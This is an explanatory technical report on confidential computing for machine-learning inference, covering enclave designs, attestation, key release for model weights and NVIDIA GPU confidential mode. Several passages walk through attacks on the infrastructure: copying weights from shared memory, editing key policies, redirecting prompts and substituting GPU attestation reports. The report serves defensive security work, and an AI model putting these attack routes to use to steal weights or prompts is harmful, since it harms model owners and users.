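# Trusted execution environments for machine-learning workloads: availability, costs and limits

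## What an enclave is and whom it keeps out

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer whose code and data the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software the enclave runs, so that a remote user can check it before sending anything secret. Intel, AMD and Arm design enclaves into their server processors, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to keep their data hidden from the cloud company. AI developers have a strong interest in enclaves because anyone who can read a language model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, can copy them and run the model. Enclaves also matter to the model's users, whose prompts may contain medical notes or unreleased source code.

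Encryption routinely protects data at rest on disks and data in transit across networks. Data in use, held in the memory of a machine that is computing with it, is harder to protect. A processor ordinarily needs readable numbers to compute with, so weights and prompts stay unencrypted in memory while the model runs. A cloud customer rents a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer but shares its hardware with others. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. It belongs to the host, which is the machine outside the enclave, with its operating system and administrators. A host traditionally has unlimited access to the data of its virtual machines, so whoever controls the host can copy the model. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes this access for Linux kernel developers, and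 the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, makes the same point about cloud providers.

### The definition and its parts

The usual definition of confidential computing comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. It is the protection of data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. A TEE gives some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it (data confidentiality), cannot add, remove or change that data (data integrity), and cannot add, remove or change the code that runs there (code integrity).

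The definition requires protection to be hardware-based because anyone who controls a lower layer of a computer can usually get around protections in the layers above it. Whoever runs the operating system could therefore defeat an enclave built only in software. The definition does not require encryption, although most products use it. It also does not require a central processor, since a GPU or a network card can contain a TEE. The consortium treats attestation as an optional feature of a TEE but requires it for confidential computing. An enclave without attestation might protect its contents well, but a remote customer could not verify that.

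In practice a processor enclave combines four mechanisms, and each answers a different attacker.

Isolation means that the processor blocks other software from accessing the enclave's memory and registers. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga et al., 2023) describes how Intel's version also clears or separates the data an enclave leaves in the processor's internal buffers whenever another program runs. This guards against a compromised hypervisor and against another tenant, a customer whose virtual machine shares the same hardware. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate against a tenant, but still recommends the enclave as a second layer in case the tenant breaks out onto the host or exploits a side channel, an indirect clue such as timing from which an attacker infers data.

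With memory encryption, the processor encrypts data on its way out to main memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that no software can read. The data is readable only inside the chip package. A hypervisor that reads the memory of a virtual machine protected this way gets only ciphertext, as AMD (2020) explains in its account of SEV-SNP, the current form of its enclave technology. A thief who pulls out the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, which is called a cold boot attack, also gets only ciphertext.

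An attacker who cannot read encrypted memory may still be able to write to it. In a replay attack, the hypervisor saves a page of ciphertext and puts it back after the enclave has updated it. If the page held a list of revoked passwords, any passwords revoked since the page was saved would work again. Integrity protection prevents this. Under AMD's SEV-SNP, a virtual machine that reads one of its private pages must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. The hardware keeps a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use, and only the owner may write to a page. The hypervisor may still read the page, but it gets only ciphertext. AMD's two earlier versions, from 2016 and 2017, lacked this protection. They were designed for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious, while SEV-SNP is designed for one that is.

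The cloud administrator creates the workloads and could alter one before it starts or run it on a machine with the protection switched off. Attestation lets a customer check for both. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of the software loaded into it. The hardware reports the measurement in a statement signed with a key that traces back to the chip's root of trust, the key and circuitry that the manufacturer built in. If the measurement is wrong or there is no valid signature, the customer withholds the secrets from the workload.

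Enclaves protect least against an attacker with physical access to the server. The consortium expects confidential computing to resist attackers who read out chilled memory chips or monitor the memory bus, and excludes only long or invasive attacks such as scraping a chip open. The vendors promise less. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix for a reported attack that needs access to the motherboard, because AMD considers it outside its published threat model. Customers therefore still depend on the cloud provider to guard the building. But as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, attestation does not tell customers who operates the machine.

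The design also cannot guarantee availability, because the host can always refuse to run an enclave or switch it off. Nor does it protect against the manufacturer, or anyone who obtains the keys the manufacturer puts into its chips. The consortium's stated goal is to make reading the enclave's contents no longer worthwhile for the machine's owner. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection against an administrator in commercial offerings, but judges it insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. These positions are compatible, because an enclave stops an administrator from simply reading the memory but not a determined one who finds a flaw.

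### Process enclaves, confidential virtual machines and Nitro

Enclave designs differ in how much they put inside the boundary, and so in the size of their trusted computing base. This base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and a bug anywhere in it can break that protection.

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates part of a single program. The developer puts the sensitive part in the enclave and leaves the rest outside to deal with the operating system. This keeps the trusted computing base small and easier to review, since it includes only the processor, its firmware and the code in the enclave. Splitting a program this way requires rewriting it, so developers turned to frameworks that place entire applications in the enclave, which, as ANSSI observes, loses the advantage of a small base. SGX also slowed programs that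 need much memory or much input and output, and it did not support GPUs.

A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Existing applications run in it without changes. AMD introduced the approach with SEV, and Intel followed with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and Arm with CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture). The hypervisor stays outside and still allocates memory and processor time, but it cannot see inside the virtual machine. The three vendors enforce this differently. AMD relies on its ownership table and a small security processor on the chip. Intel adds signed software, the TDX Module, which runs in a special processor mode and handles the sensitive steps of managing the virtual machine. Arm divides memory into separate "worlds". A monitor in the most privileged world controls the table that assigns each page to a world, so the hypervisor cannot change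 the table directly, according to Cheng and colleagues.

This convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, which now includes the virtual machine's entire guest operating system and its start-up firmware. ANSSI notes that the cloud provider often supplies the firmware, although in theory the customer supplies both. Some of the provider's code then runs inside the boundary meant to keep the provider out.

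Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, offers a different kind of enclave. A Nitro Enclave is a separate virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented one, the parent instance. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the enclave has no permanent storage, no outside networking and no way to log in. It can communicate only with its parent, and even an administrator of the parent cannot see inside. AWS's own hypervisor isolates the enclave, and this works on most of the Intel, AMD and Arm-based machines that the company rents out.

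The trusted computing base therefore includes AWS's hypervisor and hardware, which SGX and the confidential virtual machines are designed to guard against. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, a Nitro Enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as an ordinary instance, and adds protection from the customer's own staff and software. AWS argues that the protection from the operator is already strong, because its system gives employees no way to log in to a server or read an instance's memory. That may well be true, but the customer is relying on AWS's engineering and word, whereas a TDX user relies on Intel's. AWS has tried to narrow this difference with a small hypervisor component that alone controls access to customers' data. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the component, which is available on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS has proved mathematically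 that it keeps virtual machines confidential and intact through the core steps of starting, running and ending them, assuming that the compiler and hardware are correct. The proof rules out many possible bugs, but AWS still runs the machine.

### What an enclave is not

Secure boot checks the signature of each piece of start-up software before running it. The machine therefore starts with approved software, but its administrators can still read every program's memory afterwards.

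A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small component that stores keys and uses them to sign or encrypt data. It can also record what software a machine started and attest to that record, so enclave systems often include a physical or virtual TPM. But a TPM cannot run a customer's program, and if it is a machine's only protection, a model served there is still readable in memory.

Homomorphic encryption goes further than an enclave in one respect, because it allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, so no chip has to keep the data secret. However, it gives the user no built-in assurance that the machine performed the right operations, and it is far too slow for large models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) concludes that the technique is not mature enough for AI at the scale required, which is why the weights must be decrypted somewhere.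 The consortium compares typical products as follows.

| Property | Hardware TEE | TPM alone | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | Yes | Keys only | Yes |
| Data integrity | Yes | Keys only | Yes, if the code is intact |
| Code integrity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs arbitrary programs | Yes | No | Partly |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | No |

### The parties and the machinery of inference

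Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguish three parties to it. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the model's calculations) from the other two. The data owner, who sends the prompts, wants to hide the prompts and answers. The service provider, which supplies the machines, has nothing to hide but wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets.

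A system may protect the model's weights without protecting the prompts, or the reverse. A company that installs its model in a customer's data centre may care only about the weights, while a hospital using a freely available model cares only about the prompts. If a program handles both secrets, all the parties must also be able to inspect it, because an enclave shields a program that leaks prompts just as well as one that keeps them secret.

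An accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning, such as a GPU or a more specialised design like Google's TPU. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to that chip, which holds the weights during inference. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's processor and its devices. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In prefill, the accelerator processes all of a prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the weights again for each new token. A batch is a set of requests that the accelerator processes together, so that one pass through the weights serves many users.

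### An attack on a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company serves a model with 70 billion weights from a rented virtual machine, and an attacker has gained root (unrestricted administrator rights) on the host. The weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Without an enclave, the attacker can copy the weights from memory. Even if the company has encrypted the file on disk, its server program decrypts the weights into memory to use them. The attacker uses the hypervisor to save the virtual machine's memory to a file, as an administrator would when taking a routine snapshot, and finds the weights there in long, regular blocks. Sending the 140 gigabytes out over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about two minutes.

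Now the company moves to a confidential virtual machine. The weights arrive encrypted, and the company's key server releases the key only after checking the attestation. If the attacker repeats the snapshot or copies the file from disk, they get ciphertext. Overwriting the enclave's memory fails or causes an error. If the measurement covers the server program, changing that program to send the weights elsewhere also changes the measurement, and the key server withholds the key. Unless the enclave itself has a flaw, the attacker cannot get the weights, but they can still shut the service down, or watch which pages of memory the enclave touches and guess from the pattern what software it runs.

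This holds as long as the model runs on the processor, but a model of this size would run very slowly there. The company wants accelerators, and with 80 gigabytes of memory on each, it needs at least two. An ordinary accelerator is outside the enclave's boundary, and the processor blocks its access to the enclave's private memory. The enclave therefore has to copy the weights into shared memory, from which the accelerator fetches them across PCIe. TDX does not protect shared memory, as Cheng and colleagues warn, so the customer has to encrypt whatever passes through it. Encryption helps only if the receiver can decrypt the data in private, which an ordinary accelerator cannot do.

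An attacker can therefore copy all 140 gigabytes of weights from shared memory during the transfer to the accelerator, without breaching the processor enclave. An attacker who misses the transfer can try the accelerator's debugging functions, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic single out as a danger because they include dumps of its memory. This can be done at any time while the service runs, because decode needs the weights for every token and they stay in accelerator memory. Prompts and answers also pass through shared memory in readable form, and the intermediate results that the two GPUs exchange over NVLink are readable too. Keeping the weights secret requires an accelerator that can isolate its own memory, decrypt what it receives and attest to its own state.

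## How an enclave proves what it runs and receives secrets

In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, the company's key server released the decryption key only after checking the enclave's attestation. That check matters because an enclave protects whatever program runs inside it, including an attacker's.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects of approved software. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a key. One computer can be both verifier and relying party, as the company's key server is. The document's use cases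 include a manufacturer that gives a machine-learning model, or the key to it, only to devices that pass attestation.

### Attestation step by step

AMD's SEV-SNP is a good example of the process, and Intel's TDX works in much the same way. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), from the company Confidential.ai, describes the process in detail.

It begins with a measured launch. The host supplies the initial memory of the virtual machine page by page, and the security processor on the AMD chip keeps a running digest of what it loads. For each page it computes

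new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Since each digest goes into the next, the final value changes if anyone alters a single byte, moves a page to another address or loads the pages in a different order. This final value is the measurement.

The measurement usually covers the start-up firmware, the Linux kernel, the small file system that the kernel starts from, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover anything the virtual machine loads later, such as programs on a disk. These often include the program that serves an AI model, so the developer has to extend the protection to it. The developer can, for example, include a hash of the disk among the measured components and have the kernel check each block against it. TDX also has four registers to which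 software can add measurements after launch.

Once it is running, the virtual machine requests a report from the security processor over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read or alter. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on. Debugging would expose the virtual machine to the host. Software inside the virtual machine can fill another 64 bytes of the report with any data, and these bytes are essential for delivering secrets. The security processor signs the whole report.

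The verifier then needs a reason to trust the signature. AMD fuses a secret into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives its signing key from this secret and its firmware versions. A chip with updated firmware therefore signs with a different key, which lets a verifier refuse reports from versions with known flaws. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key. The verifier follows this chain back to the root and checks AMD's list of revoked certificates. It should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one. The chain does not protect the verifier if someone extracts a chip's secret and forges reports with it, as researchers have done on an older generation of AMD chips.

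A genuine report may also be out of date. The host could record a valid report, restart the machine with altered software and show the old report to the next customer. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the virtual machine puts it in the 64 bytes. If the nonce appears in the signed report, the chip must have signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. Timestamps would also work, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. Even a fresh report describes only one moment, since the machine's state can change right afterwards.

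In the last step, the verifier compares the report with reference values. A valid signature shows only that the report comes from genuine AMD hardware. Anyone can rent such hardware, start a program that steals prompts and get a correctly signed report of it. The developer therefore computes the measurement of the approved software in advance, and the verifier rejects any report with a different measurement. It also rejects a report if debugging is on, the firmware is too old or the 64 bytes do not hold the expected value.

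By that time an altered virtual machine has already run, although it has received no secrets. An owner who wants to prevent this can sign the expected measurement and give it to the host along with the software. The security processor then compares the expected measurement with the actual one at the end of the launch and stops the virtual machine from running if they differ.

### How the enclave receives the model's key

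Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for delivering a model to an enclave. The enclave's program is a generic loader that can run many models. The loader contains no secrets, because its image is unencrypted and anyone with a copy could extract them. The encrypted weights arrive separately.

The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and keeps them in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service (key service) then encrypts the data key with another key, which it holds. This method, called envelope encryption, means the key service only has to process a short key instead of 140 gigabytes of weights. When the enclave starts, it obtains the data key as follows.

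1. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key through the host.
2. It generates a new pair of keys, keeps the private key to itself and requests a report that includes the public key.
3. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the report and the encrypted data key.
4. The key service verifies the report and checks the measurement against its policy, the rules on who may use the key.
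5. If the report passes, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights in its own protected memory.

The host carries all these messages but cannot read the keys or the weights in them. The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise the host could send the key service a genuine report together with a public key of its own, and get back a data key it could decrypt.

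According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, customers of AWS's key service write the reference measurements into the key's policy, and the service allows decryption only if the attestation document matches them. The service then encrypts its response with the public key in the attestation document.

### Where to put the key service

With this design, a thief only needs permission from the key service and doesn't have to find the key, so the weights are only as safe as the service's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where the key service could run.

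The most convenient place to keep the key is the model owner's account with the cloud provider, whose key service may already support enclaves. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's login to this account can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage and look up which key protects them. The key's policy allows decryption only for an enclave with the right measurement, so the attacker edits the policy to allow it for themselves as well. They then download the weights, have the key service decrypt the data key, and use it to decrypt the weights on their own machine, all without attacking the enclave. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, because it runs the key service. This arrangement therefore protects the owner from a compromised host, but not from a compromised account or a dishonest provider.

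The model owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, where the cloud account's administrators cannot edit the policy. The owner then has to build the service securely, connect it to the enclave over an outside network, and write the code that checks attestation documents. That code is hard to get right, and if it checks the signature incorrectly, an attacker can start a malicious enclave and receive the key. The owner's staff can presumably still change the policy, so this option makes most sense for an owner that trusts its staff more than its cloud account.

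The key service can also run inside the enclave. The enclave generates the key and never releases it, so no administrator has a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security for weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the top two effectively require this arrangement. Those levels are meant to protect dangerous models against attackers up to the most capable states. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when the enclave stops. An enclave that stays on all the time can keep the key in its encrypted memory, but if it crashes, the owner can't decrypt the weights without another copy of the key. Keeping that copy outside the enclave could again give an administrator access to it.

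Wherever the key service runs, someone has to keep its policy up to date. Suppose the developers replace a flawed enclave program, but the policy still accepts the old program's measurement. An attacker who controls the host can then start the old version, let it receive the key and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, and advise owners to withdraw a version's access as soon as they retire it. They also recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, owners could keep the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

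### Sending a prompt to an attested key

A user can protect a prompt in much the same way. The enclave generates a key pair and includes the public key in its report. The user's device verifies the report and encrypts the prompt with that key, so only the enclave can read it. The answer comes back encrypted too.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects a prompt on its way to the service, but the connection often ends at a gateway outside the enclave, where the provider can read the prompt. In June 2026 Google released open-source software that sets up a TLS connection with attestation between the user's application and the server program in the enclave (announced in Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*).

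The device also has to make sure that the machine receiving the prompt is the enclave it has checked. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attack that is possible without this assurance. An attacker redirects the user's connection to a server the attacker controls, reads the prompt and passes it on to the real enclave. The user notices nothing because the enclave returns a correct answer.

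In some systems, the attestation report covers the long-lived private key of the service's web certificate. Anyone who steals that key can pose as the enclave on an ordinary computer until the service replaces the key. A key that exists for only one connection is much less useful to a thief. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, a system that attests such a key and holds back the user's data until the check succeeds. It completed one-kilobyte requests in 56.9% to 65.5% less time than a system that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

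One-time keys do not help if the attacker runs an enclave that passes the user's checks and leaks what it receives. It might pass because the user's device accepts any genuine enclave without comparing measurements, or because the attacker runs the approved software on a machine they have physically tampered with.

### What a valid report proves and what it leaves open

A valid report proves less than many customers need. It proves only that software with a particular measurement started in a virtual machine on a genuine chip of a particular kind, with particular firmware, and that this virtual machine supplied the 64 bytes.

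A program that leaks prompts can still have a valid attestation report, so someone must also audit the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the model owner and the service provider own the code jointly, or that they publish it so that users can inspect it too. A generic loader rarely has to change, which keeps the audit manageable. But the enclave also contains an operating system and large libraries such as PyTorch, and an attacker could exploit a bug in any of them after launch without changing the measurement. Developers should therefore start from an empty image and add only what the program needs.

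The audit is also useless if the program in the enclave differs from the source code that the auditors read. Whoever compiles the program could add a few lines that leak the weights, and so could an attacker who broke into the build system. With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces the same binary. One party publishes the binary, and the others compile the code themselves and check that they get an identical result. The build must be controlled carefully, because a timestamp or a newer library version is enough to change the measurement. If a reproducible build is not possible, analysts can use special tools to compare the binary with the source code.

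Reproducible builds do not expose a malicious compiler if all the parties use it. This risk is realistic because build tools are a good target for attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk in which Aumasson and Merino showed that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have inserted malware.

Most users will never compile or read the code, but a public log lets them benefit from the work of those who do. The operator records the measurement of every release in the log, which anyone can read and whose entries can't be changed or removed. The user's device refuses to send a prompt to any enclave whose measurement is not in the log. The operator could still release a malicious version, but its measurement would stay in the log as evidence, and outside researchers could examine the version if the operator also published the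 binary. As long as everyone sees the same log, the operator also can't secretly give one user a special version. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, relies on this kind of log.

If the cloud provider verifies the reports, the customer still has to trust the provider. An independent verifier avoids this. With Intel Trust Authority, for example, Intel checks the reports and issues a signed token with the result. The service became generally available in June 2026 for Google's Confidential Space, where several organisations can analyse their combined data without showing it to each other or to Google. Lugani and Narjala write that customers can now have Intel check the environment before they release any keys to it. A customer whose enclave runs on Intel processors already has to trust Intel, so the service adds no new party to trust, but it also doesn't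 protect against a mistake or a leaked key at Intel.

Finally, the customer cannot tell from the enclave's report whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in a place where an attacker could carry out the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes combining the report with evidence from a TPM in the same machine, so that the chip maker and the data centre's operator both confirm the machine's identity. Google already provides part of this by signing the certificates of the virtual TPMs in its cloud (Rezabek et al., 2026). The customer then also has to trust the provider to issue correct certificates.

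A verifier could also accept only specific chips that it knows are in a safe place. AMD's reports can identify the individual chip, but cloud providers may choose a type of signing key that hides its identity.

### Binding the processor and the GPU

A large model also needs an accelerator, which has to prove its own state. When an NVIDIA GPU works as part of a TEE, it runs in confidential mode and produces a separate attestation report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes a process much like AMD's. The GPU signs its measurements with a key that traces back to NVIDIA, and the verifier compares them with a list of approved values.

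However, two valid reports do not prove that the GPU that produced one of them is connected to the virtual machine that produced the other. Suppose the company's key service requests a report from each and checks them separately. An attacker who controls the host can connect the virtual machine to a GPU with confidential mode switched off, pass the key service's nonce to a properly protected GPU elsewhere, and return that GPU's report. Both reports are genuine and fresh, so the key service releases the key. If the software in the virtual machine does not check the GPU for itself, it then sends the weights to the unprotected GPU, where the attacker can copy them.

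The virtual machine therefore has to obtain and check the attestation of the GPU it is actually using. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of AI models, requires this. The key service can tell from the measurement whether the virtual machine runs software that performs the check. So the service's confidence in the GPU depends on the processor's report, and if an attacker can forge that report, the GPU's report adds little. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article on such attacks, NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a specific virtual machine, which let researchers use a valid report from another GPU.

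*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to bind the two. The virtual machine embeds the GPU's report in the part of the TDX report that software can fill, so the processor's signature covers both. This part has only 64 bytes, so it can hold a hash of the GPU's report but not the report itself.

Intel Trust Authority also covers attestation of both chips. It verifies the processor's evidence itself, sends the GPU's to NVIDIA's verification service and returns a single token with both results, for up to eight GPUs at once (Intel, 2026). Intel recommends attesting both together over attesting the GPU alone. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and an enclave that needs one to get its key cannot start serving. A single token does not by itself prove that the chips are connected, since the evidence for each is collected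 independently.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for such results that addresses this problem. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes a field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The field is optional, so a careful key service should release a key only if the field is present and true. The service should also check more than the overall verdict, because in the draft's sample token the processor passes even though its firmware is listed as out of date.

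Kostal and colleagues assume that nobody adds a GPU after the check, because the token describes only the hardware present at the time, and that the GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink. The second assumption is a serious restriction for AI. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two GPUs, and if they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, the draft's guarantees do not apply.

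## How the protected boundary is extended to a GPU

An accelerator can fully join an enclave only if its maker has built protection into the chip. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had this protection since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A customer can attach an accelerator that lacks this protection to a confidential virtual machine, but the processor then treats the accelerator as part of the untrusted host.

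### What an unprotected accelerator leaves readable

Disks and network cards work well as untrusted devices because they only store or forward data, so the virtual machine can encrypt everything before handing it over. A GPU, however, needs the data in readable form to compute with it. AMD (2023) explains in a white paper on trusted devices that the GPU itself must take part in any protocol that protects its traffic.

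The host can read the weights and prompts sent to an unprotected accelerator, as well as the commands that tell it what to compute. The host can also access the accelerator directly. A PCIe device exposes its control registers and memory through windows in the computer's address space, and on an ordinary GPU the host's administrators can read and change both, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The processor enclave then protects only what never leaves the processor, such as the server program's TLS keys. A cloud provider can promise that its hypervisor blocks all access to the GPU's registers and memory through those windows, but the customer is then trusting the hypervisor again.

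The idea of giving a GPU its own enclave goes back to Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos, Vaswani and Bruno. They proposed changes to the command processor, the unit that receives all of the GPU's work. Because NVIDIA's hardware is closed, they could only evaluate the design by emulation. Other researchers tried to avoid changing the hardware. One system, Honeycomb, analysed GPU programs when they were loaded to check that they were safe to run.

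NVIDIA and Microsoft tested an intermediate design on the A100, the generation before Hopper. Microsoft describes a mode in which the A100 sets aside a protected region of its memory, blocks the host and other GPUs from reading it, and allows only encrypted and authenticated traffic in and out. This kept data confidential, but it did not hide the code or protect the integrity of the data or code. The H100 added those protections and became the first commercial GPU with a complete TEE.

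### From power-on to the first computation

NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. The GPU's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside that virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's outline of the start-up process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, adds much of the detail for the H100.

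To start a GPU in confidential mode, an administrator sets a flag in a small memory chip on the GPU board and resets the GPU. The GPU then performs a secure boot, in which each component checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware. On boards with an external security chip, that chip and the GPU's own read-only start-up code both check the first firmware. This firmware runs on the Foundation Security Processor, which then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), the GPU's control processor. Another security processor, SEC2, starts last.

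The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so it passes through unprotected memory on its way to the GPU. The host could alter it there, but the signature check would then fail.

In confidential mode, the GPU also enables a firewall. Most of its memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot reach through the PCIe windows, and most of its control registers are hidden from the host. The researchers tested how many registers were hidden by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 fields still returned a value.

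The firewall also restricts outgoing access. Once a GPU compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside that region. A malicious or faulty GPU program therefore cannot write the weights directly to memory that the host can read. Data leaves through other engines, chiefly the copy engines, which encrypt it first. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and restricts the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health.

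Next, the driver and the GSP open a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys with them. They agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets the hypervisor carry their messages without learning the secret. On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, each of which has one key per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the driver.

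The GPU still has to prove its identity. Like AMD's processors, it signs its attestation report with a key derived from its firmware and a secret fused into the chip. The report contains 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's root key, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and downloads the approved measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware versions.

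The driver accepts no work until a "ready" flag is set. NVIDIA's attestation software sets the flag after a successful check, but a user can also set it by hand (NVIDIA, 2025), so the flag doesn't prove that anyone checked the attestation report.

These keys last only as long as the session. If the driver unloads, they are lost, and the GPU will not start a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. Linux normally unloads the driver's state when no program is using the GPU. NVIDIA therefore tells customers in its operations guide (2025) to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded.

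### How commands and data reach the GPU

The processor does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory, even after a successful attestation. All traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU goes through bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory that the host can also read. Data in these buffers must therefore be encrypted, or signed if it only needs protection from changes.

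To copy data to the GPU, the driver software encrypts it on the processor and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region. When data is copied from the GPU, the copy engine encrypts it and the driver decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confirmed that the processor does its share of this work by monitoring the encryption library while they copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU. They counted 17,505 decryptions of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. Only about one processor core at a time does this work for each GPU, which limits copying speed.

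The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Besides encrypting a message, AES-GCM produces a short tag that the receiver recalculates with its own copy of the key. If the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the receiver rejects the message. The encryption of each message also depends on a counter, which the sender and receiver track separately. If the host resends an old message, the receiver's counter has already advanced, so the check fails.

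AES-GCM becomes insecure if a sender uses the same counter value twice with the same key, so the keys must be replaced before the counter runs out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically, but the release notes from the same month list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, transfers fail once the counter runs out, and NVIDIA advises customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

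Commands need protection too, because an attacker who could change them could make the GPU run different code. The driver sends management commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory and encrypts the contents of each command with a key it shares only with the GSP. The GSP checks and decrypts each command before carrying it out.

Accounts differ on how the GPU receives the commands that start kernels, the programs that do its computing. Asad and Grunseid write that each command takes the encrypted path to the GSP, and they attribute a fixed delay per kernel to this. The IBM and Ohio State researchers could not observe the path the commands take, because the software that starts kernels is closed-source. They suspect that the commands go through SEC2, which can verify and decrypt but not encrypt. The delay is well measured, but its exact cause is uncertain.

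### One prompt from the network card and back

Suppose a user sends a prompt to the company's 70-billion-parameter model, which now runs on GPUs in confidential mode. The TLS connection ends inside the enclave, and the prompt changes form several times on its way to the GPU and back.

| Place | Is the text readable there? | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Network card and host memory | No, encrypted with TLS | The user's device and the server program in the enclave |
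| Virtual machine's private memory | Only inside the processor; the memory chips hold ciphertext | The processor's memory controller |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe, towards the GPU | No, encrypted with AES-GCM | The driver and the GPU's copy engine |
| GPU memory and compute engines | Yes, behind the firewall | No key is involved |
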